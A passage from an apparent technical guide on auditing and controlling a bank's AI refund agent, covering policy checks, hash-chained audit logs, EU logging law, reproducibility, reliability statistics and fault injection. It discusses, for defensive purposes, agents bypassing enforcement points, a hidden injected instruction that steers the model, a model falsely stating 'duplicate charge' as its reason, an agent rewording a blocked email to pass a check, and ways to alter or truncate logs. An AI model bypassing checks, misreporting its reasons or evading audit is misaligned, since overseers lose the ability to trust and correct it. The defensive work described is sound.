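The most basic weakness is that an action can bypass the check. Tang and colleagues' guarantees cover only actions that go through their enforcement points. Kaptein and colleagues also assume that the architecture intercepts every action, but an agent that writes its own code might break that assumption. The bank can reduce this risk by giving only the payment function access to the refunds account. It can then match every payment that leaves the account with an "allow" decision or an employee's approval. A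 payment without a match means that somebody or something has bypassed the check. When an outside supplier runs the agent and provides only its logs, the bank can detect violations but can't prevent them with this check, so it should not let such an agent pay anyone directly.

Rules also cannot express everything the bank intends. Tang and colleagues give the example of an instruction to relax loss checks "for institutional accounts after-hours", which does not specify which loss measure to use, how to prove that an account is institutional, or how to undo a mistake. Rule 5 of the refund rules is also too vague until someone lists the "signs of fraud". Some of this judgement may need another model. But Kaptein and colleagues require the policy to give the same answer to the same inputs, so that an auditor can repeat the decision, and they would treat a judging model's output as one more step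 in the path. The bank could let such a model change "allow" to "ask a person", but never the reverse. A complaint that fooled the model could then lead only to actions that the fixed rules already permit.

Misleading inputs can defeat even a precise rule. Like the token issuer, the decision point must take the original card number from the bank's records. Otherwise, rule 1 would compare the agent's claim with itself. Tang and colleagues' proofs assume that the data feeds, the clocks and the software that prepares each request are trustworthy, so the bank has to protect those too. The reasons in a SAFR envelope are useful to an investigator, but a model may have written them, so they should not count as evidence that the customer is owed money.

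Evaluating the rules for a refund takes very little time, and the customer would not notice an extra second spent looking up fresh records. Waiting for a person to decide, however, can take hours. Systems that must act within milliseconds cannot wait that long, so their operators need limits narrow enough for the software to decide every case alone.

A decision point that serves every agent in the bank can fail for all of them at once. The bank has chosen to refuse payments when the service stops, but the service may also keep running with a bad rule. If someone types 5,000 instead of 500 in rule 4, every copy of the service will apply the wrong limit, so spare copies don't protect against the error. The payment function should therefore keep its own 500-dollar cap, which nobody can change through the shared rulebook. For rule changes, SAGE-Fin's procedure is a good model. A new rule first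 runs on prepared cases, then alongside the live system without affecting it. It takes effect only with the owner's approval and a way to undo it.

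## Keeping records that can answer an auditor's questions

To find payments that bypassed the policy check, the bank matches each payment to an "allow" decision, so it needs a reliable record of those decisions. It needs the same record when an auditor asks, a year later, why it sent 80 dollars to a particular card.

A record can be inadequate for an audit in three ways. It lacks integrity if somebody has altered it, completeness if entries are missing, and sufficiency if it omits a fact the auditor needs, even when it is genuine and complete. Cryptography helps a great deal with integrity and partly with completeness, but not with sufficiency. For example, if no log entry gives the version of the rulebook, an auditor cannot tell from the log which rules applied in March, even if all two million entries are unaltered.

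### One refund, field by field

Compliance guidance, as *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) summarises it, asks for the agent's identity, the person who authorised it, the data it accessed and how sensitive that data was, the operation, the outcome of the policy check, and a tamper-evident time stamp. Tallam also wants the whole chain of delegation, the specific rules behind the decision, and confirmation that each component carried the decision out. For the customer who was charged 80 dollars twice, the bank's record might look like this:

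| Field | Entry | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | Entry 48,213, 3 November, 10:02:17 | When it happened, and whether the numbering has gaps |
| Agent | Refund agent 7 | Who acted |
| Authority | Manager in card services, then the agent, then a token for 80 dollars, with expiry times | On whose behalf, and within what limits |
| Trigger | Complaint 5591, from a logged-in customer | Why the case existed |
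| Request | Refund 80 dollars to the card ending 4402 | What the agent tried to do |
| Facts used | References of both charges; no earlier refunds; day's total so far 6,140 dollars; data from 9:52 | What the decision rested on |
| Rules | Rulebook version 31; only rule 6 applied | Which policy was in force |
| Decision | Allow; no human approval needed | What the check decided |
| Versions | Model, prompt, tool list and software | Which deployment this was |
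| Earlier attempts | None | Whether this was a retry |
| Stated reason | "Duplicate charge" (model output) | What the model gave as its reason |
| Fingerprints | Those of the previous entry and this one | Whether anyone has altered the record |
| Result, in a later entry | Payment sent at 10:02:19 | Whether the money moved |

The bank's own software should supply every field except the stated reason, because a model can misreport what it did. The result needs a separate entry because nobody may edit a stored entry. Tallam handles corrections the same way, with a new record that refers to the old one.

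The log field for earlier attempts is easy to overlook. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, rewrites the message, and gets human approval on the second attempt. If the log shows only the email that was sent, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent followed the rules or found a way round them.

One missing field can make a rule impossible to check. An auditor who checks a rule against a record can find that the agent complied, that it broke the rule, or that the record doesn't contain enough information to tell. If the bank never logs the age of its transaction data, nobody can check the one-hour limit in rule 3 for any refund.

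### How a hash chain exposes a changed entry

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint. With SHA-256, a widely used one, changing a single character gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share one. A hash chain computes each entry's fingerprint from the entry itself and the fingerprint before it:

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

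Here eᵢ is the i-th entry, hᵢ is its fingerprint, and ‖ means "followed by". The chain starts from a fixed value, h₀. Real fingerprints have 64 characters, but the invented ones below have four.

| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allow 80 dollars to the original card | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Deny 60 dollars to a new card | 7c1e | b940 |
| 3 | Allow 450 dollars to the original card | b940 | 2fd6 |

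Suppose an employee changes "deny" to "allow" in entry 2. The auditor recomputes the fingerprint from 7c1e and the new text, and gets 51a8 instead of b940. If the employee also replaced b940 with 51a8, entry 2 passes, but entry 3's fingerprint no longer matches because it was computed from b940.

The employee could then recompute every later fingerprint, and the whole chain would verify. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, acknowledges that someone with enough access to rewrite the whole table leaves no trace inside it. An auditor can detect the rewrite only by comparing the chain with a copy of a fingerprint stored elsewhere. The people who run the agent should therefore not also control its log. NIST's SP 800-53 covers the separation of duties in control AC-5 and the protection of audit information from unauthorised changes and deletion in AU-9.

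### Why a lost entry can go unnoticed

If the last entry in a chain disappears, the earlier entries still match, so the shorter chain passes verification. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) gives the example of an agent that issues a 450-dollar refund just before the database crashes and loses its last few seconds of data. The money has gone, and nothing in the chain shows that a record ever existed. Shaw also produced this kind of loss in an experiment with a deliberately weakened database. *PerceptFence* (2026), which describes a privacy filter for AI assistants that can see a user's screen, warns that the filter's own chain check accepts a shortened log and even an empty one.

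A thief can exploit this by deleting the newest entries after a fraudulent refund. The usual defence is a checkpoint, a signed note of the chain's length and latest fingerprint. If the bank sends "entry 3, 2fd6" to an outside service whose records nobody at the bank can overwrite, an auditor who later finds only two entries knows one is missing. A checkpoint on the same server gives much less protection, because the thief can delete it along with the entries.

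The checkpoints in *Mandato* (2026) each cover a batch of records and carry a time stamp. If an officially recognised provider issues the stamp, EU law presumes that the checkpoint is intact. aiAuthZ lets operators copy the latest fingerprint to locked storage or a public log. Outside copies also help against an operator who shows different auditors different versions of the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that nobody can detect this from a single log, so the auditors have to compare fingerprints.

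Entries written since the last checkpoint remain exposed. At 2,000 complaints a day and one checkpoint a minute, that is one or two decisions on average. Checkpoints also don't help with an action that the system never recorded. To prevent such gaps, the software Shaw studied stores each decision before it returns an answer, and refuses to answer if it can't store the decision. The bank's rule that payments stop when the log store is down has the same purpose.

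With this order, the decision point may store "allow" and then fail before the payment function receives the answer. Shaw warns auditors not to treat a recorded decision as proof that the action ran. The bank therefore needs the separate result entry. When the bank matches payments with decisions, it may find a payment without a decision, which could mean that an entry was lost or a check was bypassed. A decision without a payment is usually harmless.

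Gaps in the middle of a case are harder to find. A missing entry for human approval could mean that nobody approved the refund or that the approval system failed to log it. Nian and colleagues regard this as an unsolved measurement problem and suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase. The bank could end each complaint's log with an entry giving the number of steps taken, so an auditor who finds only six of seven entries knows to look further.

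### Whether the record answers the question

An organisation's logs may not contain the answers an auditor needs. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) tests whether they do, using 64 synthetic cases, each with one agent decision and some records of it. The cases cover eight kinds of evidence, including signed delegation chains, reasoning records and tool firewall logs, each in eight conditions. In one condition the evidence is complete. In the others it has defects such as a missing policy, a missing delegation, conflicting identities, or a record of only the final action.

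Solozobov then applied several tests of whether the records were sufficient. A test overclaims when it passes a case that lacks something the question requires.

| Test | Cases passed | Wrongly passed | Overclaim rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trace of the agent's steps exists | 56 | 48 | 75% |
| A record in a valid format (schema) exists | 56 | 48 | 75% |
| A ledger entry exists | 40 | 32 | 50% |
| Four standard kinds of document are all present | 8 | 0 | 0% |
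| A validator for that kind of evidence accepts it | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| Solozobov's own scorer | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| Pass everything | 64 | 56 | 87.5% |

Checking whether a trace existed did little better than passing every case. The trace, schema and ledger tests all failed to detect any case with a missing delegation, a missing policy or conflicting identities, all of which prevent an auditor from establishing authority.

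Solozobov's scorer had an overclaim rate of zero, but so did the two stricter tests, and so would a test that rejected every case. The scorer also assessed eight properties of each case, such as who acted and under which policy. It was correct on 288 of these 512 assessments (56.25%), and on only a quarter of those about what action the agent had requested or carried out.

A small synthetic experiment by one author can still refute the general assumption that a record is sufficient if it contains a trace, because a trace can exist while the policy is missing. But the experiment cannot show how often real organisations make this mistake, because its rates depend on the mix of cases, seven-eighths of which are defective by design. If half had been complete, the trace test would have overclaimed on about 43% of cases. For the trace, schema and ledger tests, all eight cases in each condition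 gave the same result, so the 64 cases are closer to eight independent observations. No outside reviewer checked the correct answers, which came from Solozobov's own rules.

The bank can use the same method on its own records. It could take 40 refund records, remove the rulebook version or the delegation from half of them, and ask reviewers which rule applied and who authorised each payment. It would then count every confident answer that the record doesn't support as an overclaim.

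### Why the model's stated reason is weak evidence

An auditor who asks why the bank paid 80 dollars may be asking why the bank's software allowed the refund or why the model requested it. The first question is much easier to answer and has a firm answer, because the decision point is ordinary code and the record contains the rules and facts it used.

The model generates an explanation in the same way as any other text, and nothing checks the explanation against the computation that produced the request. If the model requested a refund because of the dishonest shop owner's hidden instruction, and the bank then asks for a reason, the model may well output "duplicate charge", because that is the usual reason for a refund request. Reasoning that the model writes before it acts is somewhat better evidence, since it becomes part of the input to the next step, but the request may still depend on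 something the model never wrote down.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) nevertheless recommends that developers log reasoning traces, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information. A trace that quotes the shop owner's instruction would show an investigator where to look, but the bank should label such text as model output. Solozobov's benchmark likewise separates evidence that somebody can verify or replay from evidence that is "merely narrated". The bank can learn more about what influenced the model by rerunning the decision with one input changed.

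### What agent projects record today

In April 2026, Nian and colleagues reported 617 security findings from an automated scan of six prominent open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. The scanner rated 269 of the findings critical, and 64% of all findings concerned tools that accept a model's output without validating it. The scan did not assess the quality of the projects' logs.

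Nian and colleagues argue that a system with such basic flaws is unlikely to produce trustworthy audit evidence. The argument is convincing where agents don't authenticate one another, because their logs then can't reliably show who did what. It is weaker for unvalidated input, since a tool can run a malicious command and still log it accurately. Their review of published work is more direct evidence. Only two of the approaches they examined protected records against undetected changes, and none met all five of their conditions for a sound audit.

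Keeping these records adds little delay. Nian and colleagues cite a test of Aegis, a program that checks each tool call and stores a signed, chained record of it. Over 1,000 calls, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. Aegis records which agent made the call but not the full chain of delegation behind it, so the bank would have to add that field.

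Reconstructing events afterwards is a poor substitute for keeping records. One method hides statistical marks in each agent's text so that an investigator can work out which agent wrote which passage without logs. But when all the agents' names were removed, it attributed only 21% to 24% of the text correctly. It also can't show whether anyone complied with a policy.

### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act requires logs for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The amending regulation of 8 July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, postponed these duties but left the three main articles on logging unchanged. According to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they provide as follows:

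- Article 12 requires that the system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use.
- Article 19 requires the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, to keep the logs under its control. The period must suit the system's purpose and last at least six months, unless other law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise.
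- Article 26(6) puts the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

Providers and deployers that are financial institutions under EU financial services law must keep these logs with the documentation they must already keep under that law. The bank would first need to check whether the refund agent is high-risk, which depends mainly on Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses.

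The duties apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on that list, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by EU product-safety laws. A system already in use by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, but one intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. For some product-related systems, the European Commission may limit the duties in Articles 12 and 19 where product law gives equivalent protection.

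A bank could satisfy these articles and still be unable to answer its auditor's questions, because the articles don't mention hash chains, rulebook versions or delegated authority. The draft European standard *prEN 18229-1* (iTeh Standards, 2026) gives more detail on which events to log. Keeping logs for six months is also too short if a customer complains after a year. Providers must keep technical documentation for ten years, so in the fifth year an authority could learn how a system was designed but perhaps not what it did.

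### Full records and privacy

The longer a bank keeps its logs, the more harm a leak can do. A complaint about a duplicate charge from a cancer clinic reveals that the customer may be ill, and a full log stores that information again. Kaptein and colleagues note that the audit trail contains the data it is meant to protect, and suggest splitting it in two. The bank would always keep the decision data, such as the agent, rule, outcome and time, and give auditors broad access to it. It would store the content, such as the complaint and transaction details, under stricter controls and open it only to investigate an incident.

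Deleting content from an ordinary hash chain would break it, because each fingerprint depends on the full entry. aiAuthZ avoids this by chaining a fingerprint of the content instead of the content itself. When the retention period ends, the software erases the encrypted content, keeps the entry and logs the erasure, and the chain remains verifiable. Tallam says an organisation that wants to delete whole entries must either keep the proofs that link the rest or accept a date before which nobody can check the chain.

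Mandato also stores fingerprints (hashes) in place of sensitive values, so the bank can later reveal a value and prove it is the original. A plain fingerprint of a card number would be unsafe because an insider could hash every possible number until one matched. Combining each number with a long secret random value before hashing prevents this.

Another method is to encrypt the content and destroy the key. *Agent Flight Recorder* notes that the organisation must also destroy or replace the master key for the period, because the software can otherwise regenerate the keys for individual entries from it. Whether this counts as erasure under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, still depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining data can be linked to a person. In the bank's log, a complaint number, an amount and a time might be enough to identify the customer.

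Erasing content also limits what an auditor can check. An auditor could still confirm that rule 6 allowed the refund, but not whether the complaint described a duplicate charge. The bank should therefore decide which questions it must be able to answer after erasure, and store the fields needed to answer them, such as the references of the two charges, with the decision data. It should keep the complaint itself for at least as long as somebody can dispute the refund.

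## Making results reproducible when model outputs vary

People use "reproducible" for at least four different things, and a bank can achieve three of them even if its model never produces the same text twice. Suppose an auditor asks the bank to rerun the case of the 80-dollar refund, and the model now outputs a request to pass the complaint to staff. The different output does not prove that the original record is wrong or that the bank's test results are worthless.

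- Exact replay: the same input produces the same output, word for word.
- Decision replay: the same record produces the same policy decision. The bank gives the stored facts and version 31 of its rulebook to the decision point, which returns "allow" again.
- Repeatable evaluation: a second round of testing gives the same result within a stated margin.
- Reconstruction: an investigator works out from the stored records what happened, without running the model.

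Decision replay is the easiest to automate because it doesn't involve the model. Solozobov describes products from Styra and Permit.io that replay old authorisation decisions against changed rules. The bank could replay last month's refunds against a draft of version 32 to see which ones the draft would have refused.

A repeatable evaluation needs a margin for differences between scores, because scores vary by chance. If the agent decides 990 of 1,000 test complaints correctly, it could get nine more or nine fewer right on a second sample of 1,000 similar complaints, even if nothing has changed. The bank should state the margin before the second test so that it can't choose one to fit the result.

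### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each position it computes a score for every possible token, and the software picks one at random, favouring those with higher scores. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and a number called a seed fixes the random draws. At temperature zero the software always picks the token with the highest score, so it should produce the same text every time for the same prompt.

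Even a model that always picks the highest-scoring word often gives different outputs for the same input, because computers round numbers. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. It computes (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because it rounds 100.4 down after each addition, but it computes 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. A model adds up many numbers, and adding them in a different order can shift its scores slightly. If "refund" and "escalate" are almost tied, the shift can change which one scores higher, and the model then generates the rest of its output from a different word.

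The order of addition can depend on how busy the server is. Providers process many customers' requests in batches, and the low-level programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, may divide up the sums differently when the batch size changes. Another customer's traffic can therefore change the bank's answer. *CoRun* (2026) identifies batching as a major source of variation when users have fixed the seed and sampling settings. It cites earlier work on hosted models in which supposedly deterministic runs produced gaps of up to 70% between the best and worst task scores.

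Engineers can remove the variation caused by batching. Thinking Machines Lab, a US AI company, introduced "batch-invariant" computation, which gives the same result whatever else is in the batch but is slower. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a server handling 11 requests at once. Only one needed deterministic output, but the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and throughput fell by 56%, to about 415 tokens a second. *LLM-42* suggests that this slowdown may be why deterministic inference is still largely confined to debugging and verification. *CoRun* argues that full batch invariance is stricter than necessary, and gets deterministic output by controlling how the server schedules and pads requests. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), newer serving systems have reduced the slowdown, but it is still noticeable.

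Outputs can also change for reasons unrelated to rounding. A provider can alter the model, the serving software or the hardware without changing the product name. Results can also depend on which company hosts the model. OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to competing hosts, explains in *τ²-Bench* that it runs one airline customer-service test across them to measure how much they differ. It uses the results to decide where to send traffic. A bank that buys access through such a service should keep both the model and the host fixed.

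The data changes as well. If the shop returned the 80 dollars between the first and second runs, the agent should give a different answer.

### What the bank can hold fixed

Hsu and colleagues want evaluators to fix and record the software, data formats, policies, evaluation tools, data snapshots and randomness settings used in each evaluation. How much of this the bank can do depends on who runs the model.

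| What affects the result | If the bank runs the model | If a provider hosts it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the learned numbers) | Keep a copy and its fingerprint | Request a dated version, if there is one |
| Prompt, tool list, agent software, rulebook | Fix and store | Fix and store |
| Temperature and seed | Fix | Fix where the provider allows it |
| Kernels, serving software, hardware | Fix | Outside the bank's control |
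| Batch size and other traffic | Fix, at a cost in speed | Outside the bank's control |
| Filters or instructions the provider adds | None | Outside the bank's control, and perhaps invisible |
| Account data and tool responses | Store what the model received | Store what the model received |

Some models don't let users set the temperature. For this reason, Rabanser, Narayanan and colleagues, who tested 15 models for *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, had to leave the reasoning models at their providers' default settings. A provider can also retire a dated version, and the bank can then no longer rerun the model that handled last year's refunds.

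The bank should therefore store the model's actual outputs. It can later run them through its own software again, with a test version of the payment function, and check that every step after the model gives the same result. This works with any provider. When an outside assessor needs to repeat a test but can't see the customers' data, Hsu and colleagues suggest a cryptographic commitment, a fingerprint that lets the assessor confirm that the inputs have not changed.

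The bank can check for updates the provider hasn't announced by sending the agent the same 200 test complaints every night. If the agent has decided between 188 and 193 of them correctly each night for a month and then drops to 180, something has probably changed. The bank would then have to treat the agent as a changed deployment and retest it.

An announced update can also make an agent worse at a particular job. Toloka, a company that sells AI evaluations, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 the same 711 business tasks, five times each, and checked whether each run left the database in exactly the right state. *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* reports that the GPT-5.6 version called Sol succeeded 62.0% of the time at medium effort, against 65.7% for GPT-5.5, although Sol was ahead on seven of eight public agent tests. Many of the new failures came from extra actions, such as opening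 a duplicate case. Toloka ran the older model in April and May and the newer one in July, so it can't rule out a hidden change in OpenAI's systems as the cause.

### How many clean runs a claim needs

Suppose the bank runs n independent tests, and the model never requests a payment to the wrong card. The true rate of such requests, p, may still be above zero. The probability of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

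(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

To claim a rate under 0.1%, the bank therefore needs about 3,000 runs without a violation. If it plans to allow one violation, it needs about 4,750 runs. It has to choose the number of runs in advance and report every attempt. An agent that breaks the rule in exactly 0.1% of runs has a 5% chance of passing a 3,000-run test. If the bank repeats the test up to ten times and reports only a pass, that chance rises to 40%.

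At 2,000 complaints a day, a rate of 0.1% still means two bad requests every day. To show that there would be fewer than one a year, the bank would need about 2.2 million clean runs. It cannot realistically test the model that many times, so it has to rely on the payment function to reject bad requests.

Errors also build up over a long task. If each step succeeds 99.5% of the time and the steps are independent, the probability that twenty in a row succeed is

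0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.905

or about 90%. To complete 99% of twenty-step tasks, the agent would need about 99.95% reliability at each step. Solozobov compares this to Lusser's law, an engineering rule for components connected in series, and notes that it holds only if the steps are independent and their reliability stays constant.

If the steps are not independent, the agent may complete more tasks. It completes 99.5% if all the failures fall in the same few tasks, and 90% if no two failures share a task. The more serious problem is that an early misreading or a long history can make later steps less reliable. If the last ten steps succeed only 98% of the time, the agent completes about 78% of tasks. The bank should therefore measure the completion rate for whole complaints instead of multiplying the success rates of single steps.

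### Related scenarios and adversaries

The 3/n rule assumes that every run is a fresh, independent draw from the cases the agent will meet. Test sets rarely work like that. Suppose the bank reaches 3,000 runs by running 100 complaints 30 times each. If the agent treats a given complaint the same way every time, the 29 repeats add nothing, and the bound is 3%, not 0.1%. A standard correction estimates the number of independent runs as

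n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of runs per complaint and ρ is the correlation between them, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ρ at 0.5, the 3,000 runs are worth about 194, and the bound is 1.5%. But if no run contains a violation, the results give no information about how violations cluster, so the bank can't estimate ρ from them. The cautious choice is to count distinct complaints.

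Even distinct complaints may follow the same template. Toloka treated its five runs of each task as repeated measurements of that task, and grouped the 711 tasks into 86 families that shared a template. If a model had broken no rules in all 3,555 runs, the upper bound on its rate of rule-breaking would be 0.08% counting runs, 0.4% counting tasks and 3.5% counting families. Repeating a complaint shows how the agent handles that complaint, but finding out how it handles other kinds requires testing it on them.

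The mix of test cases must also match the live service. Engineers traditionally measure reliability against an operational profile, which is the range of demands a system will face and how often each occurs. Rabanser and colleagues point out that no such profile exists for an agent that can meet arbitrary web pages and instructions. One is possible for the refund agent because its domain is narrow, and the bank could draw its test complaints at random from recent ones.

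A violation rate estimated from random testing doesn't hold against an adversary. Suppose one wording in a million makes the model request a refund to a stranger's card. Random testing will almost never find that wording, but a thief can search for it and then use it every day. After that, the violation rate depends on how often the thief uses it. The bank can report the number and kinds of attacks it tried and how much effort it put into them, but it shouldn't convert "no successful attacks in 3,000 attempts" into a violation rate of 0.1%.

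### How consistent agents are in repeated runs

Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency on two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve web browsing and working with files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, including refunds, and they used only the 26 tasks that earlier researchers had checked for grading errors. They report running every task five times, at temperature zero where possible.

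Their measure of outcome consistency is

C_out = average of (2p̂ − 1)² over all tasks

where p̂ is the share of runs in which the agent completed a task. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and an even split scores 0. An earlier version of the formula gave 0 to every task with mixed results, so outcome-consistency figures from the preprint are out of date, as Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains.

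The following scores come from Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and its counterparts for GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from March 2024.

| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.2 | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.5% | 60.3% | 20.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.829 | 0.795 | 0.761 |
| Same mix of actions | 0.883 | 0.857 | 0.760 |
| Same order of actions | 0.815 | 0.754 | 0.613 |
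| Same use of time and money | 0.840 | 0.811 | 0.783 |

Accuracy nearly quadrupled from the oldest model to the newest, while outcome consistency rose by less than a tenth. Claude 3 Haiku scores well on consistency mainly because it fails the same tasks every time, so a consistency score means little without an accuracy score.

The differences in outcome consistency are also very small in absolute terms. The published figures fit three runs of each of the 26 tasks rather than five, since 79.5% is 62 successes out of 78 runs. If so, GPT-5.5 had mixed results on five tasks, GPT-5.2 on six and Claude 3 Haiku on seven. GPT-5.5 completed 23 or 24 tasks at least once but only 18 or 19 every time. The number completed every time should matter more to a bank that pays refunds unattended.

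Open-ended work is less predictable. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists an overall consistency of 0.84 on the airline tasks but 0.61 on GAIA. Models also commonly repeat the same mix of actions more consistently than the same order. On Princeton's *Provider* page for Google, Gemini 3.5 Flash scores 0.82 for the mix and 0.61 for the order. Across all 15 models, average outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87.

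On the airline tasks, every model's most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which is relevant to the refund agent. The newest models broke the rules much less often overall.

The bank can use these measurements as a starting point but not as an estimate for its own agent, because they cover 26 customer-service tasks and one agent design per benchmark, and the newest model dates from May 2026. The simulated customer also varies what it writes, which may account for some of the inconsistency. Rabanser and colleagues add that temperature zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the most accurate settings.

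### Exact replay or a documented range

Some engineers want to require exact replay. US aviation rules already require flight-critical software to execute deterministically, and *CoRun* reports that determinism is becoming an explicit requirement in model evaluation and debugging. Exact replay greatly simplifies investigations, because if the bank removes the dishonest shop owner's hidden instruction and the output changes, it knows the instruction was the cause. Without determinism, the bank has to run both versions many times and compare how often each result occurs. Exact replay can also show that a stored output came from the stated model.

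The alternative is to accept that the model varies, measure the range of its outputs, and require exact repeatability only from the controls around it. *Stochastic CHAOS* goes further and opposes deterministic inference, treating variability as essential to how these models work. A narrower objection is that a deterministic agent can still treat equivalent requests differently. It may refund a customer who writes "I was charged twice" but refuse one who writes "you took my money two times", and give the same two answers on every run. Rabanser and colleagues found that many models remain sensitive to this kind of rewording. Testing each complaint once in deterministic mode could therefore hide how close the agent came to a different answer.

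The two approaches support different claims:

| Claim | Evidence that supports it |
|---|---|
| This model produced this output from this input | Exact replay |
| The rules in force allowed this payment | Decision replay from the stored record |
| The agent decides at least 98% of complaints correctly | Repeated evaluation on independent complaints |
| The agent cannot pay more than 500 dollars | Exactly repeatable tests of the payment function, and proof that nothing bypasses it |
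| This is what happened on 3 November | Reconstruction from the records |

For the refund agent, a documented range with exact controls is the better basis, because the most important claims about the agent concern what the payment function permits, and the bank can't replay a hosted model's runs exactly. If the bank ran its own model, it could keep a deterministic copy for investigations and use the faster mode for customers. It would have to test the faster mode too, because the two modes can give different answers to the same complaint.

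The choice is harder where no fixed rule can check the result. Suppose a benefits office uses a model to assess whether an applicant's illness prevents her from working, and the model refuses her claim. Running her case twenty times with ordinary variation would be more informative than an exact replay, which would repeat the refusal without confirming it. If the model approves the claim in eleven of those runs, it was about as likely to approve as to refuse, and the office should give the case to a person.

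## Testing failure behaviour by causing failures

The bank has decided what the refund agent should do when the limit check, the log store or the staff queue stops, but it doesn't yet know whether the software will do it. Real outages are too rare to test this, and the first may come during an attempted theft. Engineers therefore use fault injection, deliberately breaking or slowing a component to see how the whole system behaves. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of teams of agents, explains that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for in a live system.

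### How to run a test

Suppose the bank wants to test its rule that payments stop when the limit check stops.

1. Write down the expected result first. While the check is down, no refund leaves the bank, and every affected complaint reaches the staff queue within a minute. Payments resume only after a manager approves the restart. If the team waits to see what happens before deciding what is acceptable, almost any result will pass.
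2. Break the component under realistic load. The bank uses a copy of the system with test accounts and sends complaints on a fixed timetable. A test program that waits for each answer before sending the next complaint slows down whenever the system does, which hides the queue that would build up on a real day.
3. Judge the outcome from outside the system. The tester keeps a separate list of every complaint and answer, and compares it with the test ledger, where the money moves. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents*, warn that a tool's success message may show only that it wrote a file, not that the intended change took place.
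4. Run the same test on a deliberately weakened version, such as a payment function that pays whenever the limit check fails to answer. If this version also passes, the test can't detect the failure, and the first pass meant nothing.
5. Repair the component and check the recovery. The tester looks for refunds that went out twice, complaints that nobody picked up, and old data that the system still treats as current. Wang and colleagues note that recovery can bring back results that later changes had made invalid.

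The bank should make the component fail in different ways. When a service crashes, its connections usually break and the caller gets an error at once, but when it freezes, the connections stay open with no response and the caller waits until its own deadline. A bank that tests only crashes may never discover that its payment function has no deadline.

Some companies inject faults into live systems, a practice called chaos engineering. The bank could inject faults into one of several copies of the staff queue, but a failed payment test on the live system would send real money. To compare two versions of the agent fairly, the bank should give both the same faults at the same points. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) does this by generating its fault schedules from fixed seeds.

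### Shaw's test of a decision point

In November 2026 Shaw reported a test of this kind on Oathpost, a policy decision point for agents. Before an agent uses a tool, a client library in the agent's program sends Oathpost a permission request. Oathpost evaluates the rules in two separate engines, whose results must match, and checks delegations and approvals. It returns a decision only after its database has saved that decision to the hash chain. If any step fails, it returns an error instead.

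If the library receives no answer within two seconds, it follows the agent's fail mode. Under "closed", the call does not run. Under "open with alert", the call runs and the library saves a gap marker, which records that the call had no decision.

Shaw defined a complete record by five properties:

- If a client received a decision, the chain holds exactly one record of it, with the same outcome.
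- No request has more than one decision record.
- Every decision record belongs to a request that a client actually sent.
- The chain verifies, with no gaps in its numbering.
- A fail-closed agent runs a call only after a recorded "allow", and a fail-open agent leaves a decision or a gap marker for every call it runs.

Each run lasted 75 seconds at 30 requests a second, and most faults began 20 seconds into the run and ended at 40 seconds. Shaw repeated each of 13 faults five times and added five runs without a fault, for a total of 70 runs and 155,946 requests. A checker outside Oathpost then compared the clients' own records with the chain. Clients received 125,112 decisions and 29,166 refusals, and 1,668 requests got no answer.

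| What Shaw broke | Refused | No answer | No answer, but recorded | Answered after two seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database stopped or killed | 5,596 | 0 | 0 | 434 |
| Database frozen | 2,567 | 36 | 31 | 161 |
| Network to the database cut (two versions) | 5,143 | 88 | 47 | 371 |
| Database slowed (two speeds) | 4,829 | 312 | 205 | 567 |
| Storage for records full | 1,836 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Decision point killed three times per run | 352 | 1,232 | 4 | 833 |
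| Rule engine killed or frozen | 5,562 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cache killed or frozen | 3,281 | 0 | 0 | 2,182 |
| All 13 faults | 29,166 | 1,668 | 287 | 4,548 |

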